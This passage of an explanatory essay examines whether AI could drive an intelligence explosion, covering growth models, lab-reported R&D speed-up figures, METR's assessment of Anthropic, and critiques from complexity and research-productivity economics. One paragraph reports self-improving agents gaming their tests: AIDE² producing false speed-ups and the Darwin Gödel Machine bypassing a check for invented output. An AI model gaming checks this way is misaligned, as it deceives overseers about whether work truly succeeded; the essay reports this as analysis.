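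Suppose each trip around the loop produces one doubling in the example where λ/β is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months. After 26 doublings, or about 6.2 years, the next trip would take slightly less than a month. If no trip can take less than a month, efficiency doubles once a month from then on. This limit keeps efficiency finite, but 7.5 years from the start, when the singularity would otherwise have occurred, efficiency has still doubled about 40 times, to roughly a trillion times its starting level.

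The steady monthly doubling follows only if each cycle keeps multiplying efficiency by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't establish it. If λ/β stayed above 1, the growing number of researchers could achieve more than one doubling in a month, and growth would stay super-exponential without becoming infinite. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear.

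If each generation of AI improves on the last by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential, the only phase in which it does. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the AI approaches a ceiling.

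This ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips or neural networks may be much worse than the best possible designs, or the available data may contain too little information about some subjects. The first AI in the series might also have flaws that its successors can't overcome. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

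Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings, after AI research is fully automated. In the example, the lower ceiling would end the explosion after 5.6 years, before the one-month floor made any difference. The higher ceiling would let it continue for about 8.5 years.

### Could anyone see a singularity coming?

Ord argues that a limited stretch of data can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, unless one already knows which equation the growth follows. A measure of AI ability would never become infinite if its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, yet many people would probably suspect a singularity if they saw it grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but the elasticity might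 fall later.

The choice of scale matters less here than it does for judging whether progress is exponential. Taking the logarithm of a measure can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

Since generation times determine whether a singularity is possible, Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training. A fall from six months to three would show that the loop was getting faster. It would be even more useful to know how much of the remaining time could be cut and how much is taken up by experiments and training runs that can't be sped up.

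Ord also warns that AI could make research dangerously fast without self-reinforcing acceleration. If it made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

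## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough?

AI systems already help develop better AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In 2026 the leading companies published many new figures about it, and outside researchers tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. According to Whitfill and Cunningham, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven co-authors, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback from AI into better AI. Nathan Lambert, who also works on AI, counts only feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes something stricter, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without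 human help, and the company acknowledges that "we are not there yet".

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this argument by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. A feedback loop could run for years without being strong enough to cause this.

### A loop in miniature

The startup Weco tried a small version of the loop in 2026. In its AIDE² project, one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The pseudonymous Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes the cycle such projects share: the system proposes a change, runs it, tests the result, keeps the change if it helped, and starts again. People still choose the goal, the tests and the budget.

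The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter machine that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so today's systems rely on test scores. An agent can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test. AIDE² produced some false speed-ups, and a similar system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, bypassed a check for invented output.

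Weco claims to have reached only the first of three levels of self-improvement. Its agent changed the software around a language model but not the model itself.

### How strong must the loop be?

The core loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

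returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation, to about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The efficiency figure is Ho's 2024 estimate for pretraining. The effort figure combines growth in laboratory staff, which was two- to threefold a year, with growth in the world's supply of AI chips, which was about 3.3-fold.

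The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, which is the 4.5 points that each doubling of training computation adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), expressed on another scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training computation. The two effects could differ if some algorithmic improvements only work well in very large models, as Gundlach's results suggest.

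That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which there was almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

On their scale, this means one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

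Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles, which adds 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, research effort also doubles. With returns to research of 1, that is just enough to offset the next improvements being harder to find, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. Above this threshold of 15 percent a point, each doubling takes less time than the last.

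### Where the 9 percent comes from

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

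The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by nearly half, but research effort would need to double to keep progress at the same pace. If λ were 0.6 and all outside inputs stopped growing, each doubling would take about 20 percent longer than the last. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

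Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". The weakest part is the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

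Making engineers faster also doesn't increase total research effort by the same factor. If human work again has one-third of the weight and computing power has the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. So the known problems with the 9 percent figure mostly suggest that the loop was weaker than the figure implies.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving. The table shows the same calculation with other published estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

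| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42 percent |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 9 percent per index point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the index has risen too slowly to be consistent with a tenfold yearly improvement.

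Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. If this computing counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster, the returns to research are lower, and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues left it out because they didn't know how much money was involved.

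### Why the loop may be getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't rely on surveys:

response of research effort to capability = γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much one extra ECI point improves each of them. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model that is one point better is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old one. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to its research effort. To reach 15 percent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI.

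No company publishes this share. It was probably still small in mid-2026, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising quickly. The loop gets stronger as companies hand more of their research to AI, even if each new model improves by no more than the last one did.

The 9 percent is also an average over a period that began with almost no benefit. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were too weak to be much use. The most recent points have probably been worth more than the first few.

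Their calibration leaves out the slower loop through revenue, which makes the estimate too low for companies whose revenue is growing. But public opposition can interrupt that loop. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Spurts and narrow progress

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. A period of faster growth can end because AI speeds up only part of model development, or because some kinds of improvement can yield only limited gains. For example, if the low-level programs that run on a chip already use half of its capacity, perfecting them can at most double efficiency.

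AI probably helps more with this kind of tuning than with new model designs, which are expensive to check. Cunningham and the METR researcher Manish Shetty compare the process to picking apples, and in their model AI agents soon run into diminishing returns. A company might therefore see rapid gains for several months, then slower ones.

The acceleration could also be narrow, and leave most work outside AI research behind. Suppose the total feedback into algorithms has a strength of 1.3, so that algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that every 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.5 percent less responsive to further gains. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate is then

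1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8

which is below 1, so they don't. In such a world, AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow. This wouldn't necessarily last, because an AI system that was good only at research might discover how to make models learn from much less data, and that would help with nearly everything.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about AI's role in research comes from AI companies themselves. The table gives their main figures and what each one measures.

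| Company | Self-reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80 percent in May 2026 | Share of the code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8 times | Code shipped per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 |
| Anthropic | 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
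| Anthropic | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025 | How often Claude beat human researchers at making research decisions |
| OpenAI | 100 times in six months | Growth in the share of research computing spent on internal coding systems |
| OpenAI | goal reached in September 2026 | An "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction |

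The figures for code are the easiest to misread. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and Claude does all of it instantly, the engineer becomes twice as productive, not eight times. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily mean the code is better.

The share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant measure because it covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the figure doesn't show whether the quarter that Claude leads is important or routine. Of these figures, only the comparison of research decisions tests judgement. Claude went from matching people to beating them nearly two times out of three, though Anthropic chose the questions.

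OpenAI's AI intern still relies heavily on human direction. It succeeds at only 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours, so it can save people time but couldn't run a research programme. OpenAI next aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Outside tests are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment led by Chenglei Si, in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. In 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt research on its own and found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and carrying it out. In the companies' published tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems. Naam found that OpenAI's agents are reliable only on very short tasks, which also makes it unlikely that they could soon work without supervision.

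### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

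The published part of the case relies mainly on the 1.9-fold faster rise in Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The timing fits, because the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to program by itself for hours. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

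Most of the help still comes from AI assisting people. One employee described giving Claude ten ideas to see which worked. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came partly from informal polls on the company's Slack, so they have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

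Even taken at face value, they don't clearly pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. A twelvefold gain would have been enough for a model 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the internal model is further ahead than that, because it is better than Opus 4.8. The latest doubling would meet the threshold if the new model were no more than about five points better than Mythos 5, a gain that takes two months at twice the industry's usual pace of 15 points a year. If the two models were a few months apart, the loop would be somewhat below the threshold, but closer to it than in the 9 percent estimate.

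Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

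*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. A company in that position might well want investors to believe in an intelligence explosion. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens to run them.

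Anthropic's earlier statements don't fit this suspicion very well, because they made the acceleration look smaller. Its safety policy has a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more tentative private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

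METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold.

### Was it really twice as fast?

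Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. With that jump accounted for, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that it could publish. He may be right, but readers have only the published evidence to judge by.

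Public models alone could support Ord's reading, since they show one jump at Mythos and an otherwise fairly steady pace. But the unreleased models continue the steeper line, which is harder to explain by a single jump. METR also repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly always found about a doubling.

Anthropic's speedup is smaller when measured against its competitors than against its own past. Part of the speedup may have been catching up, which a company can do by adopting methods that others have found. Another explanation, which METR suggests, is that rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests.

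Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in research. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI assistance doesn't by itself give Anthropic more chips or data, and that research has steep diminishing returns. Industry-wide figures allow a rough estimate of the speed-up needed. Of the 15 ECI points gained in a normal year, about ten came from more training computation and five from better methods. If the total rose 1.9-fold while computation still contributed ten points, better methods would have to contribute more than 18, nearly four times as many as before. With λ at 0.6, that would take about nine times the research effort. If the total rose 1.4-fold, which is Ord's figure, methods would have to contribute only a little over twice as many points as before, which would take less than four times the effort.

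### A faster pace or a runaway?

METR's finding and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate may look contradictory, but a loop with a strength of 0.56 can make progress much faster without making it self-sustaining. Suppose staff and chips keep growing at their old pace. An outside push that would once have improved algorithms by 1 percent now also improves the AI researchers, who add another 0.56 percent. That improvement adds 0.56 of itself, and so on:

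1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

Algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, and then stay at that pace. Training computation also grows every year, which makes the AI researchers better. Counting this growth raises the figure to about four. A speed-up as large as the one METR found could therefore come from a loop well below the threshold. If the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow again.

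Below the threshold, the pace of progress settles at a new, higher level, while above it the pace keeps rising even without more people or chips. The trend in Anthropic's scores so far became about twice as steep around October 2025. That fits a one-time increase in pace at least as well as the start of runaway acceleration, and a year of data is too little to tell which it is.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he urged the industry to slow down before this question is settled. METR found no bottleneck in chips, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming either, and they can't rule out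 a long and rapid acceleration.

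## Does growing complexity cancel the gains from better tools?

In 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that the growing difficulty of research would outweigh the gains from better tools. They offered no measurements, but economists have since estimated how fast research gets harder in fields from computer chips to soybeans. Other critics argue on theoretical grounds that there are some problems no computer can solve, however fast it is.

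### Allen and Greaves's argument

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) pointed out that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. It assumes that past rates of progress predict future ones, which works only until the rate changes. They also argued that even if hardware kept improving, running today's software faster wouldn't produce a singularity. That would take much smarter software, and they thought writing it required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

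AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the rest of the argument into three routes to such software: working out how the brain thinks, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would succeed by 2045. Duplicating a brain requires both a good scan and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird: an engineer who knew its complete anatomy still wouldn't know how it flies. Allen and Greaves also saw no sign that AI research was close to building a mind from scratch or that it was improving exponentially.

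Allen and Greaves called the underlying problem the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Major discoveries also come at irregular intervals and can force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. Kurzweil's timetable required brain science to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected the brake to slow it down. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

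AI Impacts objects that the argument doesn't give any rates. Nobody could conclude that brain science would miss a date 34 years away without knowing how fast it was moving and how much remained to be discovered.

### Kurzweil and the genome

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. In one, Kurzweil compares his law with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought that unpredictable research projects add up to a predictable trend in the same way. The comparison is rather weak, because a research field uses up its easier discoveries, while molecules behave the same however long the gas has existed.

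Allen had written that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil answered that this was impossible, because describing such a brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and its design has to come from the genome, whose instructions he now put at only tens of millions of bytes. The first figure is about right. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take about 460 trillion bytes. Kurzweil concluded that the brain's design must be highly repetitive, and he estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern recognisers built to similar plans.

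The biologist P. Z. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, had already attacked this use of the genome, arguing that it is only a seed and that the processes it starts keep adding information as the brain develops. Kurzweil didn't really dispute this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he explained that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness, and connections then organise themselves as the person interacts with the world. He estimated that the wiring holds a million times as much information as the genome.

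They mostly agreed about the biology but drew different conclusions from it. The genome limits how long the brain's initial design can be, at least if one takes the chemistry of the cell for granted, but not how hard that design is to discover or understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it.

### AI without a theory of the brain

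The argument wrongly assumed that advanced software would require a detailed understanding of human thought. Researchers have built systems that write programs, prove theorems and hold conversations, but they still have no detailed theory of how people do these things. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected within days that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scans, which these systems didn't rely on, but his general point was right.

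Deep learning succeeded with a method so simple that it surprised people who had expected the brain's abilities to need many different mechanisms. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes its writer's earlier assumption that recognising images, speaking and playing Go might each depend on separate and very complicated machinery. Deep learning then matched or beat people at a variety of such tasks.

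GPT-style language models give Kurzweil's argument some support that he didn't plan. The core of such a model takes only a few hundred lines of code, and training fills in billions of numbers. In 2011 Kurzweil said that learning adds a lot of information to a brain and can do the same for an AI system. He also noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. That point answers Allen and Greaves better than his argument about the genome does.

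As one example, they observed that AI programs couldn't infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* guessed that by the time a program could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Ordinary chatbots now make such inferences easily, but people still disagree about whether human-level AI is close.

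The brake has held up better as a description of neuroscience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that hundreds of people spent thirty years trying to understand the 302 neurons of one small worm, and that a project to simulate the animal was still less than half finished when he wrote. Biologists had published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, so this is close to what Allen and Greaves predicted with their bird example. The slow progress matters for Kurzweil because his Singularity includes a merger of human brains with computers. Engineers can hardly achieve that without understanding the brain, even though they can build an artificial mind without doing so.

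Growing complexity may be partly holding back AI research too. Companies have kept up the pace by multiplying their staff, chips and spending. If constant effort were enough to sustain progress, this expansion should have accelerated it much more than it did. Allen and Greaves expected complexity to slow progress, but it can also increase the resources needed to maintain the pace.

### How much harder has research become?

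The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured that bill. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of effective researchers

If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved. One way to count effective researchers is to divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of such workers the budget could hire, although part of the money goes on equipment. This measure gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as companies pay them less.

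The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip, which they treat as its density, doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Meanwhile, the number of effective researchers working on it rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. They kept this figure in the peer-reviewed 2020 version. Other ways of counting research across the industry give an 8- to 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

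The table gives some of their other results. Its last column converts their estimates into the returns to research used in feedback models. A value above 1 allows progress to accelerate if the technology itself supplies the research effort.

| Field | Period | Years for research productivity to halve | Returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 10 | about 5 |
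| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 7 to 11 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 9 to 16 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 11 to 21 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | 6 | 0.9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 13 | 0.3 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting the research. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose slightly by one count and fell by the other. Some cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and then less productive. Research in a field can therefore get easier for a while, perhaps because of a new method, so a few good years don't prove that it has stopped getting harder over the long run.

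Bloom and colleagues tested whether new technologies make up for the slowing of older ones, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. They looked at the whole American economy, where progress in any new field should show up. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth was somewhat lower than it had been then. They also found falling research productivity in more than 85 percent of the companies they sampled. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States.

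Spending is an imperfect measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position and adds little to technology. That would lower measured productivity even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a different objection, questioning why a constant team should be expected to deliver constant percentage growth. Doubling the transistor count is a much bigger step for a chip that already has millions of times as many transistors as the first one. Over 43 years of two-year doublings, transistor counts grow about three-million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each adds roughly 165,000 times as many transistors a year as a researcher did in 1971. Researchers have become far more productive by that standard, but Kurzweil's argument is about doublings,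 so percentage growth is the right measure for testing it.

### Exponential progress with falling productivity

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times. The extra effort offset the extra difficulty almost exactly, so growth looked smoothly exponential. A steady doubling time therefore can't rule out that research is getting harder.

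In their discussion, Bloom and colleagues describe the difficulty with Jones's research equation, setting λ to 1. For chips β is about 0.2, which means that each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as much work as the last. A team of constant size therefore needs 15 percent longer each time. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the same equation gives

(1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)^(1/0.2) ≈ 1,000

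where 0.35 is the initial growth rate and 43 the number of years. Transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold. By 2014 the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight, which is a serious slowdown but not a halt.

People can't multiply research effort 18-fold every few decades forever, because eventually there won't be enough of them. Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. If only humans did research, Allen and Greaves would have a good case in the long run.

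AI could change this by supplying the effort itself. In Ord's example of programs that improve the chips they run on, every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes 15 percent more work than the last, and the first takes two years, the second takes about 14 months. The model still reaches a finite-time singularity in less than five years. So the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with runaway growth, because chips improved so much for each increase in effort.

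The same calculation gives the opposite result for the economy as a whole. With β at 3.4, each doubling of technology takes more than ten times as much work as the last. Even if the number of researchers doubled along with the technology, each doubling would take about five times as long as the one before.

The result for chips is also much too optimistic. The measured effort includes laboratory equipment and materials, which artificial researchers can't create by copying themselves. If labour's share of the effort is s, the relevant returns are about 5s, so AI would have to supply more than a fifth of the effort to sustain the acceleration. That seems achievable, but new factories take years to build, and ordinary chips have perhaps twenty doublings of energy efficiency left. For AI software, where factories matter less, the estimated returns are close to 1 and the outcome is harder to predict.

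### Why does the work get harder?

One cause may be the amount that researchers have to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As Bloom and colleagues report, Jones showed in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and that research teams were growing. He argues that reaching the edge of a field takes longer as the field grows. Researchers can specialise, but then they need more colleagues to cover the rest.

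This is a measurable form of the complexity brake, and AI might weaken it considerably. Every human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. A single model can also draw on work from more fields than any human specialist has time to read. However, current models are weaker at judging which question to ask next than at knowing the literature.

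A second possible cause is the size of research fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of the most cited works changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited by gradually attracting attention. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on well-known ones, so promising new ideas get too little attention.

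Citations measure attention rather than truth, so a field could be advancing even while it keeps citing the same papers. But if Chu and Evans are right, artificial researchers could make matters worse by producing more papers. Doubling the number of papers wouldn't double progress if people still had to decide which ones to follow up. AI systems that read and tested everything might avoid this problem, if they didn't favour the same famous papers as the people whose writing they were trained on.

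The best-known and most disputed evidence that science has slowed comes from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). In it, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on how later work cites them. If later work cites one but not the sources it built on, the paper or patent counts as disruptive and its score approaches 1. If later work also cites those sources, the score approaches −1. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

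Holst and colleagues (2024) traced most of this decline to gaps in the data. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, since nobody can cite sources that the database doesn't list. Such entries were more common among older papers, and most of those the team checked did contain references in the original document. A plotting error had also hidden these scores of 1 from the published charts. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a meaningful decline remains after they exclude the suspect papers. Longer reference lists are another problem, because they lower a work's score by giving later papers more chances to cite it together with its sources.

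The decline in disruptiveness may be real, but the evidence for it is too fragile to rely on heavily. Even in the original analysis, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. That fits the pattern Bloom and colleagues found of more effort for the same output, and their evidence doesn't depend on citations.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

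Walsh thinks machines will probably surpass human intelligence, and in 2017 he expected this within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his arguments is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns it. People can get better at chess much more easily than they can get better at learning, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century. He observed that deep learning had become better at recognising speech and images without improving its own algorithms.

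That observation is now out of date, because AI agents do help to improve AI software. But Walsh also argues that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder even faster. He mentions that some people think this has already happened in theoretical physics.

Naam has suggested that designing minds could be a problem of this kind. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a human team builds a machine twice as intelligent as the team. The machine has twice the team's design ability, but this multiplies the level of intelligence it can reach by only √2, or about 1.41. Its successor is therefore 2.83 times as intelligent as the team, the one after that is 3.36 times as intelligent, and no later machine exceeds 4 times.

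This is a plausible way for an intelligence explosion to stop well above human level. It assumes that each machine works alone and for no longer than its predecessor did. With more time or thousands of copies, a machine could build something better than the series allows. The philosopher David Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, makes the opposite assumption, that the ability to design intelligence grows in proportion to intelligence. Logic alone doesn't establish either assumption, so the measured returns to research are more useful.

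### Problems that outgrow faster computers

Walsh also argues from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it gets larger. For some problems, the work grows so quickly that even exponential improvements in speed help little. The table shows this for a computer that can solve problems up to size 20 in the time available. Thirty doublings are about a billionfold improvement, roughly what Kurzweil's calculation requires between the early 2030s and 2045.

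| Steps needed for size n | Largest size after one doubling of speed | Largest size after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| n | 40 | 21 billion |
| n² | 28 | about 655,000 |
| n³ | 25 | about 20,000 |
| 2^n | 21 | 50 |
| n! (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1) | 20 | 26 |

The number of possibilities in guessing a secret key grows as 2^n, because each extra bit doubles it. Planning a delivery round by checking every possible order of the stops grows as n!. A van with 20 deliveries has more than two billion billion possible orders, and adding one more delivery multiplies that number by 21. If a computer can just check every order for 20 deliveries in the time available, one twice as fast still can't do it for 21. On problems like these, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth, or less, in the size of the problem that can be solved.

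The usual reply is that such problems don't have to be solved by checking every possibility. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them. Walsh grants that complexity results often concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of rules of thumb that work well in practice. He adds that these rules also have limits, because for some problems even finding a reasonably good answer is intractable.

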